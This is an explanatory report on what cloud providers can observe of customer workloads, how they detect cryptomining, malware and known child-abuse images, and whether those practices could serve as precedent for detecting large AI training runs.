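# Cloud providers' existing abuse scanning as a precedent for detecting frontier AI training

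## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's work?

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computing power or storage, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They already look for some kinds of abuse on their systems, mainly cryptocurrency mining, malware and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some people take this as a precedent for detecting very large AI training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a developer produces a new model. The question is whether providers are allowed to do that, and whether they should.

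In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation to pace the most advanced AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Someone would have to check that AI companies keep to such limits, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said who.

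*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and six interviews with commercial ones. It found that providers widely collect usage records, which they log in running the service and which cover things like billing, chip-hours, power draw and network volume. It also found that providers typically cannot, by design, inspect customer content, meaning the code, data and models that a customer stores or processes, though this is truer of some providers than others.

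For example, an imaginary customer called Tarn Labs rents 4,000 AI chips for 90 days to train a language model. (AI chips are processors, usually GPUs, that perform many simple calculations in parallel.) Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, so Tarn is smaller than the leading developers, but its provider could observe it in the same ways.

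### Identity, payment and usage records

When Tarn opens an account, the provider collects names, a billing address, card or bank details and perhaps tax numbers or identity documents. It also logs the internet address, device and time of each visit. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information. Because very few customers can afford to train frontier models, they suggest that providers commission intelligence reports on who ultimately owns these customers, as banks sometimes do for high-risk clients.

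The order itself is harder to fake, because Tarn has to ask for 4,000 chips joined by a fast network to get them. Such a request already suggests training. The bill then records how long Tarn kept the machines, and 4,000 chips for 90 days comes to 8.64 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, Tarn cannot have carried out more than about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time. Heim and colleagues call the available total a "compute budget". The bill looks the same whether Tarn used that budget for one large training run, dozens of small ones, or inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

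Some current proposals depend on that difference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one way to enforce a temporary pause on improving frontier models, making companies spend all their computing power on inference. A provider asked to check compliance would need more detailed records than an invoice.

Many providers collect hardware measurements to monitor the health of their machines. They track power consumption and temperature, and some also track how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Core use tends to stay constant during training and vary during inference. Chips also contain performance counters, which keep running totals of what the hardware has done. With totals for each level of numerical precision, providers could distinguish AI from most scientific computing, which usually needs higher precision, and measure the number of operations directly. Heim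 and colleagues describe monitoring an individual customer in that much detail as unusual, and think a provider would have to explain its policy clearly in its terms of service.

Inferring the kind of job from such records is known as workload classification, and even crude records may be enough to make some distinctions. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated detection using only a facility's power readings. They caught at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, states that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The two results are compatible because Kimpson and colleagues addressed only the narrower problem of distinguishing training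 from inference that the operator had declared.

### Network traffic and disks

The provider also runs the network that connects Tarn's servers, so it can measure how much data they exchange and when. Chips that train one model together must constantly share intermediate results, in a pattern that depends on how the developer has divided the work among them. Traffic to and from the public internet stays low during a training run, whereas serving a model to users produces a steady flow of requests and answers. The provider can see all of this from the volume and timing of traffic, without reading the data itself, which is customer content. If Tarn encrypts the data, the provider can still measure its volume.

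A provider can see only what happens on its own equipment. Heim and colleagues note that it can fairly easily piece together a run that spans several of its data centres, but if Tarn splits the work between rival providers, each sees only a part.

The disks hold the material that Tarn would most want to protect: its training text, its code, and periodic copies of the model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Providers commonly encrypt stored data by default. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Google does so for all customer content and that Amazon has done so since January 2023 for everything newly uploaded to its main storage service. This encryption protects the data from someone who steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt it if it can use the keys.

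Customers can change that by holding the keys themselves. Lu describes arrangements at Microsoft and Amazon under which the customer controls the keys and the provider cannot read the data. Google Cloud's malware scanner, for example, examines temporary copies of customers' disks but does not support disks that customers have encrypted with keys they supply or manage. If Tarn held its own keys, its provider would still know how much storage Tarn used, but the scanner could not examine its files.

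However, keys protect data only while it is stored. Tarn's programs have to decrypt the text before they can train on it, which leaves a readable copy in the machine's memory.

### Memory, virtual machines and the hypervisor

Whether the provider can read that memory depends on how it rents out the machine. Most customers receive a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system but may be only a share of a physical server. Software called the hypervisor creates and manages virtual machines, and keeps those on the same server from reaching each other's data. It runs beneath everything the customer installs and allocates the memory that the customer's programs use. A provider that controls the hypervisor can therefore build it to read that memory without installing software inside the virtual machine.

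Google's scanner for cryptocurrency miners reads the memory of running virtual machines from the hypervisor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, whereas operators of its own system, Nitro, can use only a restricted interface that does not reach customer data. AWS goes further in its technical documentation and rules out access to memory by "any system or person", which would cover automated scans as well as human operators. For AI chips, AWS makes a slightly narrower promise, quoted by AWSInsider (2024), that no Amazon employee can access the data customers send to a GPU or other AI accelerator.

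These are Amazon's descriptions of its own product, but they are easier to believe because they admit a drawback. When a rare fault appears, AWS engineers cannot examine the affected machine and must work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate hardware. If Tarn rented virtual machines from Google with the ordinary settings, a tool for reading their main memory would already exist. At Amazon, according to the company, someone would first have to redesign the system. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot inspect content, which fits Amazon much better than Google.

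Tarn could also rent whole machines, known in the industry as "bare metal". The provider installs no hypervisor on these. Customers can bring their own or do without one, as AWS explains, and they are responsible for all the software on the server. A scanner that runs in the provider's hypervisor therefore can't be used. The provider also finds it harder to collect readings from inside the machine, such as how busy the chips are or what their performance counters show. But it still supplies the electricity and bills the customer, and Heim and colleagues stress that it keeps control of the network. It would know the number of chips Tarn rented (4,000), the hours, the power draw and the traffic between servers.

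Confidential computing also prevents the provider from reading memory, even while data is being processed. The hardware ensures that a hypervisor inspecting a protected virtual machine finds only encrypted contents. According to Lu, Microsoft cannot access a customer's unencrypted data once the customer has turned the feature on. Google's scanner for cryptocurrency miners cannot read virtual machines protected this way, and Google Cloud promised in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* never to process their memory.

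An AI developer needs confidential computing to cover the AI chips as well as the main processor, and on the chips it also affects usage records. NVIDIA disables all performance counters on its H100 chip when confidential computing is fully on, because an attacker could use them for a side-channel attack, working out secret data from indirect traces of the computation. The cloud provider then loses the counters too, and they are among the most informative records for recognising a training run. A customer who adopts confidential computing only to guard its trade secrets therefore also makes its work harder to classify.

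Until recently the feature suited large training runs poorly. In one mode described in an NVIDIA operations guide, each confidential virtual machine can use only one GPU, so Tarn would have to spread its work over 4,000 virtual machines. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin platform extends the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs, and StorageReview reports that it also encrypts the links between the chips. Tarn would need 56 of these racks, and its provider would still meter the power of each rack and the traffic between them.

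Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could one day use the same technology to prove particular facts about a job, such as what kind of data went into a model, without showing the provider the data. This would need further development and the customer's cooperation.

### Which service, and whose scan

Tarn rents only infrastructure, meaning machines, disks and network capacity, and chooses what software to run on it. Infrastructure providers may also offer consumer storage, such as an online drive for photographs and documents. For consumer storage, the provider writes and runs the software, receives each item as a recognisable file and commonly holds the encryption keys, so it can examine a photograph when the user uploads it. On rented infrastructure, the customer decides what to store and in what form. The customer is also usually responsible for securing its own applications and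 data, a division of duties that Lu describes for all three large providers.

Statements about what "cloud providers" do often fail to distinguish consumer storage from rented servers. Heim and colleagues, for example, cite CSAM laws among the rules that already bind companies supplying computing power. The same company may host a photograph on a consumer drive and a training run on Tarn's servers, but be able to see much more of one than the other. A practice used on the drive is a precedent for the servers only if the differences in access and in what users expect do not matter.

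Providers run some scans for their own purposes, such as detecting fraud or abuse of their systems, whether or not the customer has asked. Other scans are security products that the customer buys or leaves switched on, and their findings go to the customer. Google's miner scanner is one of these products. Customers originally had to opt in, but Google Cloud now turns it on automatically for organisations with the Premium tier of its security service, though they can turn it off.

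If an intruder broke into Tarn's account and mined cryptocurrency on its chips, Tarn would want to be warned. But if Tarn itself were training a larger model than it had agreed to, a scan on the same terms would report this to Tarn, and Tarn could have turned the scan off beforehand. Customer-enabled scans are therefore good evidence of what providers can technically do, but weaker evidence that customers have accepted inspection on someone else's behalf.

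## How do providers find cryptocurrency miners and malware on rented machines?

A cryptocurrency mining program tries one number after another. It puts each number through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output, and checks whether the output meets a target. Whoever finds a number that works receives new coins. Most miners join a mining pool, which hands out the work and divides the reward according to how much each member contributed.

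Cryptocurrency mining is legal in the United States and most of Europe, but cloud providers restrict it in their contracts. They also sell tools for finding it, often alongside scanners for malware (software that works against the machine's owner).

### Why providers police a lawful activity

Mining cryptocurrency on rented machines is rarely profitable for someone who pays for them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Charles Parks with defrauding two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing, which he used to mine a little under $1 million of cryptocurrency. A customer who paid that bill would have lost about 70 cents of every dollar. Parks avoided paying by opening accounts under various names, persuading the providers to give him larger allowances and later billing dates, and deflecting their questions about unusual usage and overdue balances. He pleaded guilty to wire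 fraud that December.

Most people who mine in the cloud are therefore probably spending someone else's money. Parks cheated the providers. Other miners break into a customer's account or server, and the customer receives the bill. *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta, 2014) lists further reasons for providers to object: mining draws a lot of power, shortens the life of the hardware and can slow down other customers' work.

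When Google Cloud launched its mining scanner in 2022, it cited a finding that 86% of compromised cloud machines had been used for mining. This is the most familiar figure on the scale of the problem, but it is out of date and comes from a 2021 sample of only 50 machines. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024) quotes lower figures from a later Google report, in which mining motivated 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024. These are percentages of intrusions, not machines, so part of the drop from 86% may come from the change in what Google counted.

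Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, gives a very different picture. It classifies attackers' aims in cloud incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled on several companies' platforms. Attackers went after data in 73% of those incidents. Mining has no category of its own, and the two categories it could fall under, hijacked resources and "other", total only 9%. But organisations tend to call in a firm like Mandiant for serious breaches, and a miner on one neglected server is seldom serious enough.

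The same report shows that miners still exploit new flaws quickly. Attackers installed XMRig, a popular mining program, on victims' machines within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Mining remains a common reason to break into cloud machines, but the available figures do not include its current share.

### Google's memory scan

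Google's scanner, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, is part of a paid security product called Security Command Center. It scans each virtual machine immediately after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes afterward. The scanner works from the hypervisor, so it needs no program inside the virtual machine, where an intruder who controls the machine could switch it off as they might ordinary antivirus software.

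From each scan, the service collects several kinds of evidence, which Google Cloud lists in its documentation:

- the names of running programs and how much processor time each one uses
- hashes, or short fingerprints, of memory pages, the small blocks into which a computer divides its memory
- the processor's performance counters
- information about the machine code that has run

It compares this evidence with signatures of known mining software, using two methods. The first, hash matching, works because a given version of a program loads largely the same instructions into memory every time it runs. Google can compute fingerprints of those pages of memory in advance and look for them on customers' machines. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* names about 70 programs and program families that the service recognises this way. Renaming a program does not prevent a match, because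 the fingerprint depends on the contents of memory. Rebuilding it from altered source code could change enough pages to avoid one.

The other method uses YARA rules, which describe patterns to look for in files or memory. Google's mining rules match patterns such as the constants in a proof-of-work routine, the calculation that a cryptocurrency requires from its miners. A mining program rewritten from scratch must still perform that calculation to earn coins, so these patterns are harder to remove than a known program's fingerprint. Google lists ten rules, some for individual programs and some for proof-of-work routines that many programs share.

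A sample finding in the documentation shows how the methods work together. The scanner found a process named "miner", and hash matching identified it as XMRig version 6.12.2. Four YARA rules also matched: one for XMRig, one for software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, one for a proof-of-work routine called CryptoNight, and one for miners that use two particular cryptographic functions. The finding gives the process number, the command that started the program and the machine it ran on.

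The finding then appears in the customer's security console, marked as high severity, and the customer has to investigate and remove the program. If the miner disappears from later scans, the service does not close the finding automatically, because the scans cannot distinguish a miner that the customer removed from one that changed to avoid detection. Google reports each offending process at most once a day.

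A match may identify a program that is there for a good reason. Google's list includes Geth, which it describes as mining software for Ethereum. Geth is also one of the main programs for taking part in the Ethereum network, which stopped using mining in 2022. Even a program that only mines could belong to the customer. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes a way to find unauthorised mining on graphics chips, and tested it on legitimate mining programs that are also popular with criminals. The scanner can't determine who authorised a program, but the customer usually knows, so it makes sense to send the finding to the customer.

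The memory scan also looks for rootkits, a type of malware that hides inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google works out which operating system the machine is running, calculates what the kernel's fixed contents should be, and reports any differences. This can reveal tampering that nobody has seen before, because Google knows exactly what an unmodified kernel contains, which it cannot know about a customer's own programs.

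### Scanning copies of disks

A memory scan may miss malware that is stored on a disk but not running. Google therefore copies each machine's disk temporarily, at least once a day, and searches the copy for programs that match YARA rules for known malware, while the customer's machine keeps using the original disk. Each finding lists the file's location, size and fingerprint and the rule it matched, and Google rates findings as medium severity by default.

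According to Google Cloud, automated systems process the memory and disk contents, and the service analyses only what it needs to detect threats. The contents stay in the region where the customer's machine runs, although Google may store the findings elsewhere. The service must still read customer content to produce even a short alert, so it needs much deeper access than metering power or counting chip-hours.

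Google also offers the disk scan for virtual machines at Amazon, to customers on its most expensive security tier. It cannot offer the memory scan there because that scan depends on Google's own hypervisor. A customer with machines at both providers may therefore get less protection for those at Amazon.

### What the scanner would miss on an AI cluster

Suppose Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer with 4,000 rented AI chips, leaves the scanner on. Whether the scanner works depends partly on the CPUs in the rented machines. Google's scanner does not support virtual machines with Arm CPUs, which use different machine instructions from the x86 CPUs made by Intel and AMD.

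Many current AI servers contain Arm processors. NVIDIA pairs its GPUs with its Grace Arm processor in GB200 and GB300 racks, and with the newer Vera in Vera Rubin racks. Google rents out GB200 racks under the name A4X. Other AI servers use x86, including NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU machines with H100 or B200 chips. The scanner could therefore examine Tarn's machines if Tarn rented H100s from Google, but not if it rented GB200s. Google could presumably remove this limit by adapting its software and signatures to Arm.

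Confidential computing is a firmer obstacle to the memory scan, and customer-managed keys block the disk scan. An AI developer has good reason to use both, because a copy of its model's weights could be worth more than the computing time used to train the model. The disk scan also reads only three file-system formats and covers only disks attached to individual machines. It would not examine the large shared storage systems where developers often keep training data.

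Google's documentation mentions the main processor's memory and performance counters, but not the GPU's. The scanner can still recognise GPU miners, because they usually start as ordinary processes on the main processor. Google's list includes some of them, such as Claymore's and Ethminer. A training program also starts on the main processor, so its software would be visible there too.

Because of these limits, the scanner works best on ordinary Linux servers with x86 processors (its coverage of Windows miners is also limited). Criminals looking for free computing often target these servers, but the scanner does not cover many of the machines developers use to train large models.

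### Network traffic and domain look-ups

Amazon's main equivalent, GuardDuty, relies more heavily on network activity. A mining program normally has to look up its pool's domain name to get a numerical address before it can contact the pool. GuardDuty checks the look-ups made through Amazon's own service, and the addresses a machine exchanges data with, against lists of domains and addresses associated with cryptocurrency. These checks do not require access to the machine's memory, so they are compatible with Amazon's Nitro system.

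Customers have to turn GuardDuty on, and they receive its findings. Amazon advises customers who mine deliberately to set up a rule that suppresses the alerts. GuardDuty also misses DNS look-ups if the customer sends them to another company's DNS service, although it may still recognise the IP address the machine contacts afterwards.

Amazon offers a malware scan of disk copies much like Google's. It can start automatically when other evidence suggests an infection, or when the customer requests it. Unlike Google's, it can read disks encrypted under keys that the customer manages in Amazon's system, but only if the customer allows the service to use those keys.

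Microsoft sells similar protection called Defender for Cloud, which analyses domain look-ups for signs of mining and scans copies of disks for malware. Microsoft and Amazon offer software that runs inside the customer's machine to observe running programs, whereas Google observes them from the hypervisor. An intruder with enough control over the machine may be able to interfere with this software.

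Lists of known mining pools are simple to use but easy to evade, because pools change their addresses and miners can connect through a private intermediary that isn't on any list. Encryption also hides the contents of messages between miners and pools. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to find miners from the size and timing of these encrypted messages, which are short and repetitive. Over half of the mining packets in the study's data were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary packets.

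Their system divides each connection into groups of ten packets, calculates statistics such as total length and how regularly the sizes vary, and passes these to a machine-learning classifier. In tests on seven cryptocurrencies, it achieved an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This score combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of miners the system catches.

A detector with a score that high can still raise many false alarms. Shi and colleagues tested on roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, but few machines in a real cloud are mining. Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 machines, 100 of them mining, and its detector catches all the miners but wrongly flags 1% of the other machines. The detector would raise 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

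Shi and colleagues therefore added a second step. Their system contacts the suspicious address as a miner would, using the usual mining protocol, and checks whether the reply looks like a pool's. Of 149 known pool addresses, 147 gave a recognisable reply. They report a false-positive rate below 5% with this step, against an industry average of about 30%. Because that comparison is with other systems, it doesn't show how much the second step helped. The ordinary traffic in their test came from 25 simulated users in a public 2017 dataset, so the error rate on cloud servers could be quite different.

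The second step works because mining pools respond to connections from anyone. A provider that suspected a customer of training a large model would have no equivalent outside server to query.

### Detecting miners from usage records

Some researchers have tried to detect mining without inspecting memory or messages. Solanas and colleagues used only the measurements that a cloud system called OpenStack collects for billing. Every five seconds, they recorded nine figures for each virtual machine, covering its processor use and the data it moved to and from its disks and the network. They trained classifiers to distinguish mining from other work.

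Mining kept the processor busy and produced regular bursts of traffic to the pool, but some mining samples overlapped with those from a program that simulated heavy mathematical calculation. Bitcoin and Litecoin use different proof-of-work routines, yet they looked so similar that Solanas and colleagues had to combine them into one category. An attack in which 50 machines flooded another with network traffic was completely distinct from all the other activity. The experiments ran on three very small computers and had far less variety than a commercial cloud.

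Solanas and colleagues proposed using billing data only as a first filter. A provider would look more closely at a customer's machine only if the billing figures were suspicious. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it makes the false-alarm rate matter more, since each false alarm exposes an innocent customer to closer inspection.

*RADS* (Barbhuiya, Papazachos and colleagues, 2018) addresses false alarms. It describes a detector that learns each machine's normal processor and network use and looks for departures from it. Normal use also includes sudden spikes, which can cause false alarms. In a month of records from 1,750 machines in a commercial data centre, 84% had at least one spike in processor use, and 95% had a spike in network traffic.

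The detector distinguishes these spikes from attacks by calculating the average and variation over each one-minute window. A brief burst of legitimate work raises both, while mining raises the average but keeps the variation low because the miner runs continuously. In laboratory tests, the system was 90–95% accurate and had a false-positive rate of 0–3%.

However, Barbhuiya and colleagues imitated miners with a tool that keeps the processor almost fully occupied, rather than running real ones. Their result therefore shows that the system can detect sustained heavy use, which a long scientific calculation could also produce. The method also needs a history of normal behaviour, and an intruder who creates new machines in a stolen account can start mining on them before that history exists.

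Real miners can also avoid detection by using less processor time. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran two common kinds of mining malware alongside ordinary web servers and databases, and limited the miners' processor time. Some of the miners then used as little processor time as the legitimate programs, or less. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also have caught the web servers. A miner limited in this way makes fewer guesses and so earns less.

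Park and colleagues looked for a pattern that would remain detectable despite such restraint and chose system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. One neural network examines the overall pattern of calls on a machine. If it detects something suspicious, a second network examines individual processes to identify which one is mining. On 123 real samples of mining malware, the two stages achieved average F1 scores of about 96% and 92%, and the monitoring used only 0.06% of each machine's processor time. But the method requires software inside the customer's operating system, so a provider could not quietly apply it to every rented machine from outside.

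Providers can get some of that detail from hardware counters, without reading files or messages. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) notes that most hypervisors can expose these counters to virtual machines, though the option is usually off by default, and that providers could enable counter-based methods without waiting for customers to ask.

GPU readings are more relevant to detecting AI training, but the evidence is thin. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several jobs on one NVIDIA L40S chip. A stand-in for training that multiplied matrices continuously drew about 349 watts, while a stand-in for mining drew 87. The chip's software also reported that its cores were completely idle during the mining job. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because someone mining on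 a GPU to earn as much as possible would keep the chip busy, and real training has pauses that continuous multiplication does not. The experiment shows that these two programs produce different readings, but it doesn't show that a detector based on those readings would be reliable.

Customers can also watch their bills. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer alerts for unusual spending, and a thief who rents dozens of GPUs in a stolen account will soon trigger one. But billing data can arrive hours late, and the bill may not change if the thief puts a miner on a server the customer already rents by the hour.

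### What providers do on their own account

All the commercial tools described so far serve customers who want to protect their own machines. They would not have helped against Parks, because the customer was the fraudster. For cases like his, providers need checks that do not depend on the customer's cooperation. Providers publish much less about these checks, and a detailed description would help the people they are trying to catch.

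Some checks simply limit what customers can rent. Free trials attract miners because mining is profitable when the computing is free, so Google does not let trial accounts attach GPUs to their virtual machines. Providers also set quotas on how many machines or chips a new customer can rent, and consider requests for more. These limits reduce the possible loss without the provider having to know what the customer is running. Parks got around them by persuading providers to raise his quotas, and the providers then noticed his unusual usage and unpaid balances.

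Google also detects mining for its own purposes, separately from the scanner in Security Command Center, so a customer who turns the scanner off can still receive an abuse notice. Customers can have these notices recorded in their logs. A mining notice lists the machines involved and when the mining appeared to begin and end. Other types of notice cover leaked passwords or keys and attempts to break into other systems.

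Outbound attacks give providers another reason to act because they harm people who aren't customers. When a rented machine sends spam or floods a website with traffic, other networks may also block the provider's addresses, which affects innocent customers. The provider can recognise a flood from the volume of traffic alone. Large providers block or restrict the standard port for sending mail between servers, which stops many would-be spammers before they start.

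Much of what providers learn comes from complaints. Each large provider has an abuse desk, where outsiders can report that one of its machines has attacked them or is hosting something harmful. The provider looks up which customer was using the IP address at the time and usually forwards the complaint to them. Amazon asks its customers to reply within 24 hours and warns that it may block their resources or suspend their account if they don't. Because the complainant has supplied the evidence, the provider may not need to examine the machine.

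None of this would normally draw attention to Tarn Labs. It has paid its bill, negotiated its order with the provider's staff and attacked nobody, and no outsider would have a reason to complain about its training run. A provider would have to look for training specifically to notice the run.

When a provider finds abuse, it can warn the customer, stop particular machines or suspend the whole account. The right choice depends on who is responsible. Suspending a fraudster limits the provider's losses, but suspending a hacked business may take its website offline along with the miner. The provider can't distinguish these cases from the mining alone, so it also has to consider the customer's payment history, recent log-ins and reply to the warning.

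## How does hash matching find known child abuse material, and where is it used?

Online services find known CSAM much as Google's scanner finds known mining programs. They compute a hash of each picture and compare it with a list of hashes of pictures already confirmed as abuse. Hashes for photographs have to tolerate more changes than hashes for programs, because people resize, crop and compress photographs when they share them.

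### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash changes completely when a single bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used exact hash, turns "hello" into a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. Computers store "Hello" with one bit different, but its fingerprint begins 185f8db3. Two files whose exact hashes match are almost certainly identical, so false matches are not a practical worry. But a user can avoid a match by saving the picture at a slightly lower quality.

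A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and the European Commission describes it as the most widely used tool of this kind. Microsoft has never published the full method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public information:

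1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides this miniature into 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide.
3. For each square, it calculates four numbers from 0 to 255, which measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls across and down the square.

The resulting hash is a list of 144 numbers. Compressing or resizing the original hardly alters the miniature, and so hardly alters the hash. The software then calculates the distance between this hash and each hash of known abuse material, and reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

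A smaller example shows what the threshold does. Suppose each hash has only 16 bits, and the distance is the number of positions in which two hashes differ. A picture on the list has the hash 1011 0010 1110 0101. A resized copy has the hash 1011 0110 1110 0101, which differs only in the sixth position, so the distance is 1. Four users upload these pictures:

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Distance from the listed picture |
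|---|---|---|
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Innocent picture with a similar layout | 1001 0110 1010 0111 | 4 |
| Heavily cropped copy | 0011 0000 1111 1100 | 5 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1011 0010 0100 | 8 |

With a threshold of 2, the service catches the resized copy and misses the cropped one. At 5, it catches both copies but also flags the innocent picture. At 8, it flags all four pictures. No threshold sorts them all correctly, so the service has to decide how many misses it will accept to avoid false alarms.

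Longer hashes separate copies from unrelated pictures more clearly. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) measured this separation for several hashes, including NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple designed for a scanning plan it later withdrew. The hashes of unrelated pictures differed in about half their bits, as they would by chance. Resizing a picture changed 0.4% of the bits on average, and cropping changed 6%. Mirroring changed 28%, so a threshold loose enough to catch most mirror images would be much closer to the range for unrelated pictures.

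### From upload to account action

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that receives reports of child abuse material from online companies, maintains one of the main lists of hashes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them.

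A hash list can only cover files that someone has already found. A training run that produces a new AI model has no earlier copy to list, although a provider could in principle look for copies of a known file, such as stolen model weights.

When a user uploads a picture to Amazon Photos, for example, the consumer storage service compares the picture's hash with the lists using Safer, a tool made by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. Human reviewers check each match. If they confirm it, Amazon reports it to NCMEC, as US law requires, and can remove the picture or disable the account. Amazon's figure for 2025 is 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, or about seven per account.

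NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence took place and makes the report available to the police there. A report with the picture, the user's details and an internet address can start an investigation, but one that records only a match usually can't. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports contained too little information for NCMEC to determine a location.

Some companies report a matched picture without having a person look at it first. Human review is slow and unpleasant, but it catches false matches before they are reported. It can also affect whether US police need a warrant to open the file.

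### Looking for material that is on no list

Hash matching will miss newly made pictures of abuse, so companies look for these with classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate from a picture's content how likely it is to show abuse. A hash match means that a picture closely resembles one analysts have already examined, while a high classifier score means only that it resembles abuse material in general, as an innocent picture of a naked child may.

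In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to his Google account. Google's system flagged them, though they could not have been on any list of known abuse images because he had just taken them. Google closed the account, which held his email, contacts and family photographs, and reported him. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

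A human reviewer may not prevent this kind of mistake. A reviewer can easily see that a beach scene has matched an abuse picture by accident, but Mark's photographs did show a child's genitals. They were innocent because of his reason for taking them, which the pictures didn't show. A provider that tried to judge the purpose of a customer's AI training would face a similar difficulty.

### How often hash matching goes wrong

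The most common claim about PhotoDNA is that it produces one false match in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated the figure in 2023. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also gave it in a statement carried by Medianet (2025), but only as the lowest rate that some implementations report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the number to a 2019 statement by Farid, PhotoDNA's co-creator, who did not explain how he arrived at it. Steinebach mentions an even stronger claim from NCMEC, that PhotoDNA produces less than one false match in a trillion and misses fewer than 2% of copies, and suspects that the claim rests partly on mathematical assumptions.

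PhotoDNA has performed less well in independent tests. Steinebach used 2,000 easily confused photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. With a threshold of 150 on PhotoDNA's distance scale, the software recognised nearly 99% of compressed copies and confused no two photographs. But when Steinebach trimmed nine rows and columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, it recognised only 16% of the copies. A threshold of 225 raised that to 96%, but also produced false matches for 0.3% of the photographs. Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but warns that a service checking billions of pictures may need a stricter one.

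Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested those two thresholds on about 198,000 celebrity portraits. At 150, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair and missed 24.1% of the pairs that look the same to a person. At 175, it falsely matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8%. They concluded that PhotoDNA falls short of its advertised accuracy by many orders of magnitude.

That conclusion depends on whether the advertised error rate is per comparison or per image. A set of 198,000 pictures contains almost 20 billion possible pairs, so one false pair is about one error in 20 billion comparisons. That is not far from the advertised one in 50 billion, and a single error is too few to measure a rate precisely. But a service compares every upload with its whole list. At one error in 20 billion comparisons, a list of a million pictures would falsely match about one upload in 20,000. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set their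 2008 target per image, and by that standard PhotoDNA failed the test badly.

Neither study used real CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold it for help but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper. They accept that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower, because portraits are unusually alike. They are discussing the results with Microsoft and say the results are accurate for the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

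Companies' own false-positive rates depend on when they count errors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported a rate of 0.12% for 2024 after appeals, which probably leaves out some wrongly flagged users who never appealed. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and, according to BKA (2025), found just over half of them relevant under German criminal law. The rest can't all be treated as hash-matching errors, because some reports don't come from hash matching and a genuine match may show something that is not a crime in Germany.

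### Which services providers scan

Most reports to NCMEC come from services where people share pictures and messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) lists eight companies that made 81% of the reports in 2025. Seven run social media, messaging, gaming, dating or chatbot services. The eighth is Amazon's AI division, which was checking its own data. None of the eight was reporting material that customers keep on rented servers.

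Coverage is patchier for consumer storage. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that all Microsoft services use PhotoDNA, but a service can use it without checking every stored file. In December 2022, eSafety reported that Microsoft did not try to detect CSAM stored in OneDrive and that Apple did not do so in iCloud. eSafety's later *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* credits Microsoft with generally increasing its use of hash matching and Apple with taking hashes from more sources, though these improvements may not reach every stored file.

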